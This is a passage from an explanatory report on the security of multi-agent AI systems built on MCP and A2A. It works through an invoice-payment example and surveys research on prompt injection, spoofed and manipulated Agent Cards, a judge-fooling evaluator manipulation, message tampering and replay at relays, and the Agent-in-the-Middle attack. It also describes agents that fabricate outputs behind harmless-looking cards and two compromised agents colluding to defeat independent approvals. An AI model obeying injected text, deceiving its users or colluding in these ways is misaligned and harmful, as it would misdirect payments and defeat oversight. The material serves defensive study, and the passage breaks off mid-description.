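# Security of AI agents that communicate over networks and share infrastructure

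## How networked agents work and what they share

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which may search the web, read a mailbox, edit a file or move money. Two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another form a multi-agent system. Companies now build such systems from agents written by different vendors and run by different organizations. These agents find one another over networks, exchange messages and hand each other work. They also share databases, tool programs, clouds and models. Each of these connections gives an attacker a way in and can spread one agent's mistake to the others.

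An agent runs a model in a loop. A program combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools into one text and sends it to the model, which continues it. If the continuation is a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text back. The loop ends when the model gives an answer instead. At each step, the model has only this text and what it learned in training to work from. So when two agents communicate, part of one model's output becomes part of the other's input.

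An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. It picks an agent for each part, sends a description of the work and the access needed to do it, and assembles the answers, which may lead it to assign more work. Delegation means handing over a task, often with the authority to do it. Delegating to a specialist agent is useful because that agent needs fewer tools and shorter instructions, and another firm may already run a suitable one. However, the agent that finally acts has often never handled the original request.

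A company might use four agents to pay its suppliers. A mail-reading agent opens the accounts inbox, finds the invoices and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account from each. It passes these details to an orchestrator, which takes its instructions from a clerk in the accounts department. The orchestrator sends the supplier's details to a supplier-checking agent, which another firm runs as a service. If that agent reports that the supplier is genuine, the orchestrator tells a payments agent to send the money through the bank, and the payments agent does so.

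### One tool call

The payments agent reaches the bank through a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents. The connection usually follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024, when developers had to write a separate connector for nearly every pairing of an application with a data source. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. That December, Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had just launched under the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The current version dates from July 28, 2026, when the maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

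In the design described in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host application runs the model and opens a separate client, a small connecting component, for each tool server. The host keeps the full conversation, and no server should be able to read all of it or see into another server. Although the servers are isolated from each other, the host combines what they return into the single text the model works from.

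Suppose the payments agent has an order to pay a supplier 4,200 euros. The call then runs through the steps in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

1. The client sends the bank's tool server a request for its list of tools. The server returns, for each tool, a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs it accepts.
2. The host adds these descriptions to the model's input.
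3. The model generates a call that names the transfer tool and fills in the account, the amount and a reference.
4. The client sends the call. The server checks the inputs and the caller's permissions, makes the transfer and returns a result, with a flag that marks success or failure.
5. The host appends the result to the model's input, and the loop goes on.

Text that the server's operator controls enters the model's input both as a tool's description and as the result of calling it. The specification requires clients to distrust a server's annotations about how its tools behave unless they trust the server. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, and it leaves the form of the approval step to the application's developer.

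The July 2026 version also made the protocol stateless, so each request carries the protocol version and client details, and no session links one call to the next. A server that needs to track work across calls, such as a half-finished batch of payments, returns an identifier that the model copies into later calls. Under the specification, this identifier does not prove authority, so a server that authenticates its callers should check their permissions on every call.

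### One task passed between agents

The supplier-checking agent belongs to another firm, so the orchestrator cannot simply call it as a tool whose workings the company knows. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for such cases that lets agents discover one another and exchange messages and tasks. Google introduced it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025) launched it as one of its own projects that June. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August. Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026. On August 17, 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which by then had more than 250 members, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among its key backers (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). A2A is in everyday use in Huawei's phone assistant, which uses it to hand long-running tasks to agents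 inside apps (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the standard to four objects: the Agent Card, which gives an agent's identity, its skills and how to reach it; the message; the task; and the artifact, which is the task's output. *Key Concepts in A2A* (A2A Project) would call the orchestrator here the client agent and the supplier checker the remote agent.

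The orchestrator's program fetches the checker's Agent Card and picks a connection that both sides support. It sends a message with the supplier's name, tax number and bank account. The checker's server opens a task, gives it an identifier and reports its state as "submitted", then "working". If the tax number is missing, the state changes to "input required", and the orchestrator supplies the number in a further message under the same identifier. A similar state covers missing credentials. When the check is done, the checker attaches its verdict as an artifact and marks the task "completed". A task can also end as failed, canceled or rejected. After a task ends, the server returns an error for any further message to it. The orchestrator can track the task's state by requesting it repeatedly, by keeping a connection open, or by giving the checker a web address to notify.

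The company cannot see what the checker does between "working" and "completed". Ghumare explains that A2A's designers assumed the remote agent would be opaque, so the client has no access to its tools, memory, model or plan. The checker may consult three company registers, hand the job to another agent, or consult nothing, and in each case the company receives the same few states and a verdict. This is sensible for commerce between firms that guard their methods, but for security it means the company must judge the verdict without the evidence behind it.

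### The links and the shared parts

The invoice system has eight kinds of link.

| Link | What crosses it |
|---|---|
| Outside senders to the mail-reading agent | E-mails and attachments, which anyone can write |
| Clerk and orchestrator | Instructions and approvals one way, reports the other |
| Mail-reading agent to orchestrator | Extracted details and a summary of the e-mail |
| Orchestrator and supplier-checking agent | Supplier details one way, a verdict the other, over A2A and across the boundary between two firms |
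| Orchestrator and payments agent | An order to pay, with the authority to do it, and a confirmation |
| Agents and tool servers | Tool descriptions, calls and results, over MCP |
| Agents and memory store | Supplier records and notes on past invoices, in both directions |
| Agents, model gateway and model provider | The full text of every request to a model, and every reply |

Four components serve more than one agent. The memory store is an example of shared state, meaning memory, files, plans or records that several agents can read or change. It holds each supplier's bank details and payment history, and the company also lets the outside checker update it. Several agents use the tool servers that convert documents and search company registers, but only the payments agent holds credentials for the bank's tool server. Both firms rent the same model gateway, a program that forwards requests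 to a model, keeps the access keys and logs the traffic. The gateway connects to a single model provider, and all four agents run on that provider's models.

A fault can affect several components of this system in two ways. In a cascading failure, one component's fault causes faults in others that depend on it, as when a misread account number passes from the mail-reading agent to the orchestrator and then to the payments agent. In a common-cause failure, several components fail at once because they all depend on the same thing. If the model provider goes down, for example, all four agents stop, whether or not they exchange messages.

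### Why text can act as an instruction

Suppose a fraudster emails the company a PDF invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to record a different bank account. The clerk doesn't notice it, but the document server extracts it with the rest of the text, the mail-reading agent's program adds it to the model's input, and the model may follow it. This is an example of prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input so that the model treats it as an instruction.

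Attackers already hide instructions for AI agents in pages on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found such instructions in an archive of two to three billion crawled pages a month, and that the security company Forcepoint found them by searching for live cases. Many were pranks, but others were meant to steal access keys or delete files. One that Forcepoint found gave complete steps for a PayPal transaction, aimed at any agent able to make payments. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026, though neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

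Prompt injection resembles an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and a carelessly written site runs them. Parameterized queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before the user's input arrives, so that the database can never read the input as a command. Prompt injection may never have a similar fix, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A database processes commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a single sequence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data in a way that natural language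 does not. On that view, engineers have to enforce the separation outside the model.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) also supports this, with a mathematical proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same vector space, unless something in the architecture keeps the two apart. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed in practice, which has to be measured by experiment.

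Developers try to stop models from obeying instructions in tool output by wrapping each stretch of text in markers that give its role (such as developer's instructions, user's request or tool output) and training the model to rank the roles. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated why this fails. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognize the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the markers varied, the classifier could learn only their effect. When they applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening, the role it detected depended on the style of the text, and the markers made little difference. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct markers, 83% with no markers,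 and 85% when the markers attributed every word to the user.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier showed the least confusion about roles to 70% where it showed the most. This correlation could have other causes, but they also tested the effect of style directly by rewording injected passages that imitated a model's reasoning. Removing the mannerisms while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

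The models in the attack experiments date from 2025, and newer ones resist far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. These results weaken any claim that the problem is hopeless in practice. But anyone can write to an inbox and fraudulent invoices are free to send, so a low success rate is much less of a problem for an attacker than for the accounts department receiving them.

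David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on that person's behalf. Developers who cannot prevent the confusion can still limit the model's privileges. David C passes on a simple rule that, while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. The invoice company seems to comply, since its mail-reading agent cannot pay anyone, but that agent's output goes to an orchestrator, which gives orders to an agent that can. Applying the rule to each agent separately does not guarantee that the whole system will handle a stranger's e-mail safely.

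### Where an attacker starts

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and sorts attackers by where they start. It counts each entity that others can address separately as one participant, regardless of the number of underlying models, so the four invoice agents are four participants even though they all run on one provider's models.

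An outsider, such as the fraudster with the doctored PDF, controls only content or services outside the system. A user comes in through an authorized interface, so a dishonest clerk, or a thief with the clerk's password, can instruct the orchestrator directly. A third kind of attacker controls a participating agent. Someone who breaks into the supplier-checking firm can return any verdicts they like in valid A2A messages, and the company cannot see inside that firm's agent. A fourth kind controls shared infrastructure, such as the memory store or the model gateway. Yang and colleagues also count the coordinator as shared infrastructure, so they classify someone who takes over the orchestrator as an infrastructure attacker rather than a rogue participant.

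What an attacker can do depends on more than which of these positions they hold. For example, an outsider whose text reaches the payments agent can empty an account, while an intruder who can only read the gateway's logs learns a great deal but changes nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore want any description of a threat to state what the attacker can alter, how long the attacker's influence lasts, and whose interests and which property the system has to protect.

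### What interaction adds to the harm

An attack that succeeds in a multi-agent system might have worked just as well on a single agent. This matters to engineers because extra protection between agents doesn't fix a weakness that lies entirely inside one of them. Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways interaction between agents can relate to a harm.

Interaction between agents may not change the harm. If the hidden sentence in the PDF makes the mail-reading agent forward the inbox to a stranger, the same thing would happen without the other three agents.

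Interaction between agents may amplify a harm that one agent could cause alone. Suppose a sentence in an e-mail makes the mail-reading agent write a false bank account for a supplier into the shared memory store. If the agent worked alone, it would have got one invoice wrong. Because other agents rely on the store, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account, even after someone deletes the e-mail.

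Some harms arise only when separate parts are combined. For example, a thief sends an e-mail, this time with nothing hidden in it, claiming that a supplier has changed banks. The mail-reading agent accurately records the claim, and the checker correctly confirms that the supplier is a genuine company. The payments agent then follows its rule of paying confirmed suppliers at the latest account on file, and the money goes to the thief even though no agent malfunctioned. To show that a harm depends on the combination, an experimenter has to test the parts both separately and together, and Yang and colleagues cite a study of split-up malicious prompts that did so. More generally, removing the connection between agents shows whether a harm persists, shrinks or vanishes, but most of the benchmarks that could make this comparison with a single agent do not.

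Finally, some harms can be defined only between agents. Suppose that payments above 50,000 euros require the orchestrator and the supplier checker to approve independently, and that one attacker controls both. The company has lost the independence of the two approvals. The test by removal doesn't work here, because independence requires at least two agents. The experimenter must keep both agents and the approval rule, and compare a pair that judges separately with a pair that colludes.

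## How agents find one another and how impersonation works

Before the invoice company can use a supplier-checking agent, its orchestrator must find, choose and connect to one. An attacker who interferes at this stage needs no access to the company's systems, because the orchestrator sends the work to whichever agent it has chosen.

### From publishing a card to connecting

The checking firm starts by publishing an Agent Card. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, count 14 fields in a version 1.0 card, eight of them required. The provider writes the name, description and list of skills as free text, and can add sample requests to each skill. Other fields give the addresses where the agent accepts connections and the ways a client can authenticate. The firm puts the card at a fixed path on its web domain, where any client that knows the domain can fetch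 it.

A provider can make a false skill claim at this first step. *A2ABreak*, a security analysis of the A2A standard by Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), points out that providers write every part of a skill entry themselves. A2A has no mechanism for verifying what they write. A fraudster can cheaply register a domain and publish a card for an agent that supposedly checks companies against official registers, while complying with every rule in the standard.

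Next, the orchestrator's program must obtain the card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists three ways to do this: fetching it from the fixed path on a known domain, searching a catalog, or having someone configure it in advance. Advance configuration suits stable relationships, according to A2A Project's *Agent Discovery*, but the client may need to be reconfigured if the remote card changes. A2A defines no standard registry to search, and Ghumare warns that a company with many agents therefore has to build or buy its own index. How carefully anyone vets new entries then depends on who runs the index.

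An attacker can impersonate the checking firm by listing a card that copies its name and description and changes only the address, a trick known as shadowing. The attacker can also break into the firm's website and replace the real card. This second attack is harder but worse for the client, because any earlier vetting of the firm now helps the attacker.

The orchestrator then has to match the task to an agent. A2A has no formal vocabulary for skills, so a language model often makes the choice. The orchestrator's program copies the free text of the candidate cards into the model's input. An instruction hidden in a description can therefore influence the choice before the attacker's agent has received any messages, just as the white text in the PDF invoice could influence the mail-reading agent.

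Finally, the client authenticates and connects. It obtains its credentials separately, perhaps when the two firms sign a contract, and sends them with every request. It uses the first connection on the card's list that it supports. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to one agent-building framework, explains that someone who substitutes a card can redirect the calls to another host or drop an authentication requirement, because the client takes both the addresses and the requirements from the card. The company would then be sending its suppliers' tax numbers and bank account details to a stranger, and relying on the stranger's responses to pay invoices.

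### Lookalike agents and hidden abilities

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks on a system built from the A2A project's official sample code. A host agent passed users' requests to three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The researchers adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance, and used 100 test cases per domain for each of five attacks. They measured the sixth, capability cloaking, by the system's performance on 100 ordinary tasks per domain.

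In the first attack, card spoofing, they took a genuine card and made ten near-copies, each with one small change, such as an identical-looking Cyrillic letter in the agent's name, a longer web address, or a version number raised by one. A model then had to pick a card, and the attack succeeded if it picked a copy. The average success rate was about 82% across several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Grok 4. In a separate test with fewer copies, the rate was 76% with three, 87% with five and 95% with seven.

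The models did roughly as well as chance, since picking at random would fail about 75%, 83%, 88% and 90% of the time with three, five, seven and ten copies. These figures are therefore weaker evidence of the models' gullibility than they seem. The models probably could not have done much better, because the card template had no signature and nothing in the text shows whether version 1.0.0 or 1.0.1 is the original. The experiment is good evidence that a card's text cannot establish identity, whichever model reads it, and that an attacker can improve the odds by publishing more copies. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that, in open systems, a guarantee that holds only while the malicious share of participants stays below some limit is incomplete without rules on who may join and who counts as a participant.

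In capability cloaking, an agent's card looks harmless but the agent does something else. Li and colleagues added one such agent to the system. It invented its answers, inflated the numbers at least a hundredfold and labeled the output as fabricated. The system never detected the mismatch, and its score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. The sample code probably had no check for such a mismatch, so the drop in scores is more informative than the attack's 100% success rate.

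The other four attacks come after an agent has joined:

- **Agent-side request forgery:** a user supplies a file address that points into a remote agent's internal network, and the agent fetches the file with its own privileges.
- **Artifact-triggered script injection:** a malicious agent returns a document containing a script for the user's browser to run.
- **Cycle overflow:** a request sets two agents refining each other's answers without end.
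- **Half-open task flooding:** an attacker opens many tasks that stop in the "input required" state and never supplies the input, so they go on occupying capacity.

All four attacks succeeded in every trial. The researchers then put NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's filter for language-model applications, between the user and the host agent. Depending on the domain, request forgery still succeeded in 23% to 48% of trials, cycles in 66% to 73%, flooding in 85% to 91%, and script injection in 91% to 94%. The filter worked best against forgery, where a suspicious address is visible in the text. The script injection figures may overstate the danger, because an attempt counted as a success once the document reached the client agent, whether or not a browser ran the script.

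Li and colleagues tested demonstration code, which a careful company would harden before using, but there is some evidence from other systems too. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) describes AIP-Bench, a benchmark whose developers examined commercial agent platforms and demonstrated a multi-stage attack that hijacked a payment, with consequences that outsiders could verify. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) compares two other agent protocols, CORAL and ACP, and reports authentication and authorization failures at CORAL's gateway, and integrity failures and data leaks in ACP when it was not strictly configured.

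### Manipulated cards in public use

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains to find out what real Agent Cards contain, and found 310 valid ones. The public network of A2A agents therefore looks small, although the scan covered only cards that anyone can fetch directly and would have missed agents whose addresses only business partners know.

Two people independently labeled each card as benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of the 310, and all ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious. After discussing these, they settled on 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious ones and one malicious one. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency assistant and, in the middle of its marketing text, told readers to make that assistant their top recommendation, which is much less serious than stealing a payment. The labelers read only the cards and did not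 test the agents, so they could easily have labeled a plausible but false card benign.

The researchers listed ten kinds of manipulation. Three influence the choice of agent, three misrepresent what the agent can do, and four help a card get past inspection. To test detection, they took 60 benign cards from the scan and made ten altered versions of each, one per kind. The table gives the share of altered cards that each language model detected when acting as a judge.

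| Manipulation | What the attacker does | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Lowest of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Puts explicit instructions to the orchestrator in the card | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Ranking manipulation | Adds superlatives or unsupported performance figures | 100% | 75% | 17% |
| Evaluator manipulation | Addresses the security checker and asks for a favorable verdict | 97% | 88% | 20% |
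| Skill deception | Advertises skills that differ from what the agent does | 98% | 85% | 13% |
| Skill chaining | Lists skills that are harmless singly but dangerous together | 98% | 92% | 25% |
| Out-of-context skills | Adds skills foreign to the stated purpose, such as money transfers in a weather agent | 95% | 100% | 18% |
| Unicode tricks | Disguises text with lookalike characters or unusual encodings | 100% | 98% | 43% |
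| Context pollution | Buries the harmful part in a mass of irrelevant text | 92% | 73% | 48% |
| URL pivot | Gives an address that leads somewhere other than it appears to | 93% | 100% | 53% |
| Metadata gaps | Leaves fields missing, vague or contradictory | 97% | 98% | 27% |

### Screening cards before use

These judges are one part of SecCard, a validator that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues designed to inspect a card before the orchestrator's model reads it. SecCard first checks that the card has the eight required fields, then examines its content in two ways.

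One is a set of fixed rules. A program converts lookalike characters to ordinary letters and searches for seven groups of warning signs, including instruction-like phrasing, boasts, references to credentials or money transfers, suspicious addresses and skills that have little in common with the description. It adds points for the signs it finds and rates a total below 3 as benign, 3 to 7 as suspicious and 8 or more as malicious. Prompt injection cannot affect this part because it uses no language model. However, fixed rules are poor at detecting meaning. The program rated the cryptocurrency assistant's card only suspicious because its directive read like ordinary advertising.

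The other is the judge, a separate language model with no tools and no memory. SecCard gives it the fields most likely to influence an orchestrator, between markers that identify them as untrusted, and cuts the text off at 6 kilobytes. Because the judge has no tools, a hidden instruction that takes it over cannot make it act, but can still make it return a false "benign", which is all the attacker needs. This is why the evaluator-manipulation row of the table is important. SecCard lets each operator decide how to combine the rules with the judge's verdict, and the accuracy figures are for the judge.

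GPT-5.5 was the best judge of the altered cards, catching 97.0% of the 600 and wrongly flagging one of the 60 originals. Mistral Nemo, a small model that a company can run on its own hardware, caught 33.7%. On a further 260 cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written from scratch to contain attacks, detection rates ranged from 92.3% for GPT-5.5 to 25.8% for Mistral Nemo.

The 310 real cards were harder to classify. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that human labelers had called suspicious or malicious, but it also flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 129 benign cards, which would make it useless for admitting agents automatically. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught 23 with only two false alarms, but it caught just 68.8% of the altered cards. An operator who chose a model by its record on today's mostly benign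 cards could therefore choose one that misses many attacks.

The tests did not include an adaptive attacker, who would rewrite a card until it passes. An attacker could easily do this in private if the judge is a model that anyone can rent. An attacker might also evade the judge by putting harmful text after the 6-kilobyte cutoff. The rule against unusually long descriptions may catch this, but it would be safer to give the orchestrator only the text that the judge has read. The tests also did not measure how often orchestrators would have obeyed the manipulated cards, so the detection rates don't show how much harm SecCard would prevent.

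### What a signature proves

In addition to screening a card's contents, a recipient can check its digital signature, which helps establish who wrote the card. The signer keeps one of two mathematically related keys private and publishes the other. A program uses the private key to compute a signature from the exact content of a document. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the document has changed since it was signed.

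A2A uses an existing format, JSON Web Signature, to sign cards. Two programs may write the same card with different spacing or field order, so the signer's program first converts it to a standard form. It then signs this form and attaches the signature, an identifier for the key and, in Ghumare's example, an address where clients can fetch the public key. The client's program rebuilds the standard form, obtains the key and checks the signature.

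The weak point is how the client obtains the key. If it relies only on the address in the card, a fraudster can sign a false card with a new key, include that key's address, and pass the signature check. The client needs independent evidence that the key belongs to the checking firm, such as a copy of the key exchanged when the two firms signed their contract.

Lotfi and colleagues found 11 flaws in A2A version 1.0, including a gap in trust for signing keys. They used language models to turn the specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched that model for attacks that would work even if every participant obeyed all the rules and switched on every optional protection. Manual review confirmed 11 of the 16 candidates, rejected four and found one duplicate.

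Another flaw is that nobody vouches for an agent's skills. Suppose the supplier-checking firm is a real company and claims on its agent's card that the agent searches three national company registers. The firm signs the card, and the invoice company verifies the signature with a key it obtained directly from the firm. The signature proves that the firm wrote the card and that nobody has altered it since. But the signature would be just as valid if the agent searched no registers and approved every supplier.

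Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party, such as an auditor, sign a statement tying a particular skill to a particular agent and key for a limited time. Clients would accept these statements only from auditors they had chosen in advance. In a machine-checked model, this closed the gap left by the existing protections. An auditor's signature still doesn't show what the agent did on a given day, so the invoice company should occasionally test the checker with an invented supplier.

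### Proving identity on a connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, verifies who is at the other end of a connection, which a signed card does not do. The server presents a certificate in which an organization the client already trusts confirms that a public key belongs to a domain name. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key. These checks stop an attacker from posing as the checking firm's domain, but a fraudster with a similar-looking domain can still get a valid certificate for it.

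In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity. The client then typically sends a password-like token, which a thief can copy and use. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The checking firm can then be confident that a request comes from the invoice company, if the company has kept its key safe.

Domain names are less useful inside a company, where many agents may run on the same machines and start and stop within minutes. An agent there can instead have a workload identity, which is a name and a credential for one running program. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for workload identities. When an agent starts, a local service checks facts such as the machine it is on and the system account it runs under against what an administrator has registered. If they match, the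 service issues a short-lived certificate that the agent can use for mutual TLS, and replaces it before it expires. The payments agent can then refuse calls from any program except the orchestrator, without relying on a long-lived password that someone could steal from a file. However, the certificate identifies only the program, so an orchestrator following a fraudster's hidden instruction still presents a valid certificate. Limiting what an authenticated agent may do and protecting messages from changes after connection require separate measures.

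The A2A specification requires only some of these protections. Production systems must encrypt their connections. A server must authenticate every request according to the requirements it has declared, although its card need not declare any. It must also check that the caller is authorized for each operation. The specification recommends that clients verify the server's TLS certificate, and it makes signing a card optional. In the AG2 framework, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, so a firm may sign its card while some clients never check the signature.

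Signatures, TLS and SPIFFE certificates are only as strong as the cryptographic algorithms behind them. A large enough quantum computer could break several widely used algorithms, including RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first post-quantum standards, whose algorithms should withstand such a machine.

Ghumare's example signs Agent Cards with ES256, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm that is not one of the post-quantum standards. If someone learned to forge ES256 signatures, a false card could pass verification even if the client had the correct firm's key. Operators can prepare by finding out which algorithms their agents accept and making sure those algorithms can be replaced. Ghumare's code keeps a short list of accepted algorithms in the verifier's settings, but changing the list helps only once the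 software supports a replacement and the other firms have re-signed their cards with it.

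## Tampering with messages between agents

Once two agents have connected, an attacker who controls a point on the path between them can still read a message, change it, drop it, delay it, replay it (send a copy again later) or reroute it to another agent. At the invoice company, reading the messages reveals suppliers' bank details, and replaying an order to pay could send the money twice. Dropping the supplier checker's warning could let a fraud through if the orchestrator treats a missing reply as approval.

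Agents often communicate through relays, such as gateways and message brokers, which receive messages and pass them on. An attacker who breaks into a relay is on the path of every message it forwards, without having to tap a cable.

### A changed bank account

Suppose the mail-reading agent extracts the details of a genuine invoice for 4,200 euros, payable to an account ending in 31. It sends them to the orchestrator through the company's message broker, where an attacker replaces the account number with one ending in 77. The supplier checker confirms that the supplier is a real company, and the payments agent sends the money to the attacker. The attacker did not need to trick a model, so models that resist prompt injection would not have prevented the theft.

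Encryption between neighboring programs, usually with TLS, protects each connection separately. An attacker on the office network sees only scrambled data, and the receiving program detects any change to it. But the mail-reading agent and the orchestrator each have their own encrypted connection to the broker, which decrypts each message and encrypts it again before sending it on. An attacker inside the broker can change the account number between those two steps, and the checks on both connections will still pass.

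An end-to-end signature lets the orchestrator detect this tampering. The mail-reading agent signs the details, and the signature check fails if the attacker has changed even one digit. The attacker can still read the message unless the sender also encrypts its content for the final recipient.

A signature alone doesn't prevent replay. If the attacker copies the orchestrator's signed order to pay 4,200 euros and sends it again a week later, the signature is still valid because the order has not changed. The orchestrator should add a timestamp and a nonce (a value it uses only once) and sign them with the rest of the order. The payments agent keeps a list of the nonces it has accepted and rejects repeats. It also rejects any order more than, say, five minutes old, so it doesn't have to keep the nonces forever. The signed part should also name the recipient and the invoice, or the attacker could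 attach a valid order to a different invoice.

| Attacker's action | Encrypted links, attacker on the network | Encrypted links, attacker inside a relay | Relay attacker, with end-to-end signature | Relay attacker, with signed nonce and timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Stopped | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Change | Stopped | Possible | Stopped | Stopped |
| Drop | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
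| Delay | Possible | Possible | Possible | Stopped beyond the time limit |
| Replay | Stopped | Possible | Possible | Stopped |
| Reroute | Stopped | Possible | Stopped if the signed part names the recipient | Stopped if the signed part names the recipient |

None of these measures can force a relay to deliver a message. The company can make dropped messages less dangerous by requiring a signed, positive verdict from the checker before every payment. If the verdict is missing, the company holds the payment until it arrives.

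### What the agent protocols provide

In November 2025, *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* compared the protections of A2A, CORAL and ACP. In 50 trials, CORAL's server rejected every altered or replayed message, because each message had to carry an identifier tied to a verified open connection. However, the server let an attacker listen to a session by presenting the right session identifier with a wrong key or an invented agent name.

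Tampering and replay both succeeded against ACP in a simulation that was deliberately set to check only some signatures. This was almost inevitable, but it shows the danger of making signatures optional, as ACP did.

The comparison also scored each protocol's exposure across 14 categories, with one point for a confirmed weakness and half a point for a partial one. A2A scored 12, ACP 9 and CORAL 7. These scores are a poor basis for choosing a protocol because the researchers judged A2A only from earlier literature and did not test half of CORAL's categories, which they marked as theoretical.

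Zhang (2026), in *Security Analysis of Multi-agents Secured Communication and Limitations of Existing Protocols*, identified the same gap at relays. The document is a January 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. As a work in progress due to expire in July 2026, it has no authority as a standard. Zhang pointed out that A2A did not require agents to sign message contents or encrypt them end to end, so brokers and orchestrators could read and alter everything they forwarded. The draft calls for mandatory signatures on messages and the context they carry, and for relays that can route messages without access to their contents.

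A2A's first stable version followed in March 2026. Microsoft (2026) highlights additions including signed Agent Cards and improved security procedures, and a summary of a talk by two A2A maintainers (AGNTCon + MCPCon, 2026) gives a similar list. Neither list includes signed messages. A signature on a card protects only the card, so it would not reveal a changed account number in a later message. A company that doesn't fully trust its relays should therefore plan to add message signatures itself. Tyk's developer guide *A2A security* recommends defending against replay with access tokens that expire quickly, work only for the client that received them, and carry an identifier that the server records.

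### When an agent rewrites the message

Even mandatory signatures would not fully protect information that agents summarize. Suppose the supplier signs its invoice. The mail-reading agent checks the signature, then writes a two-line summary for the orchestrator. The supplier's signature covers the exact content of the invoice, so nobody can use it to check the summary. The mail-reading agent can sign the summary with its own key, but this proves only that the agent wrote it. If the agent misread the account number or obeyed an instruction hidden in the invoice, its signature on the wrong number is still valid.

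Yang and colleagues describe this as a general problem in multi-agent systems. Even when each exchange is valid on its own, the whole run can become unsafe because a summary or translation has dropped information about origin, purpose or authority that a later decision depends on.

The company could send the signed invoice along with the summary so that the payments agent can compare the two. But if a model makes this comparison, any instruction hidden in the invoice reaches the agent that controls the money. It would be safer for an ordinary program to check the supplier's signature, copy the account number and amount from fixed fields in the invoice, and block the payment if they differ from the order. This works only for suppliers that sign their invoices and use a format with such fields. It also doesn't give equivalent protection to free text, such as an explanation of why a supplier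 has changed banks.

### Messages that the receiver may obey

A conventional payment program reads an order as a few fields with fixed meanings, so an attacker who changes a field can redirect a payment but cannot give the program a new kind of task. An agent that reads ordinary language may accept a new task, and the attacker can add reasons and false claims of authority to persuade it. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) states that most multi-agent frameworks let agents act on the messages they receive without verifying them.

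*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured what an attacker could achieve by intercepting messages to just one agent, in an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker knew the system's task, but not how its agents were connected or which models they used, and could not alter the agents, their tools or any other messages. At each exchange, the attacker used a separate language model to read the intercepted messages, assess how far its previous instruction had advanced the attacker's goal, and write the targeted agent a new instruction adapted to that agent's role.

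The researchers built systems in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the default for every agent. They connected the agents in four ways:

- **Chain:** three agents, each passing its work to the next.
- **Tree:** two parent agents, each with two child agents that discuss the task and report to it.
- **Complete:** three agents that can all message each other.
- **Random:** four agents with new connections for each task.

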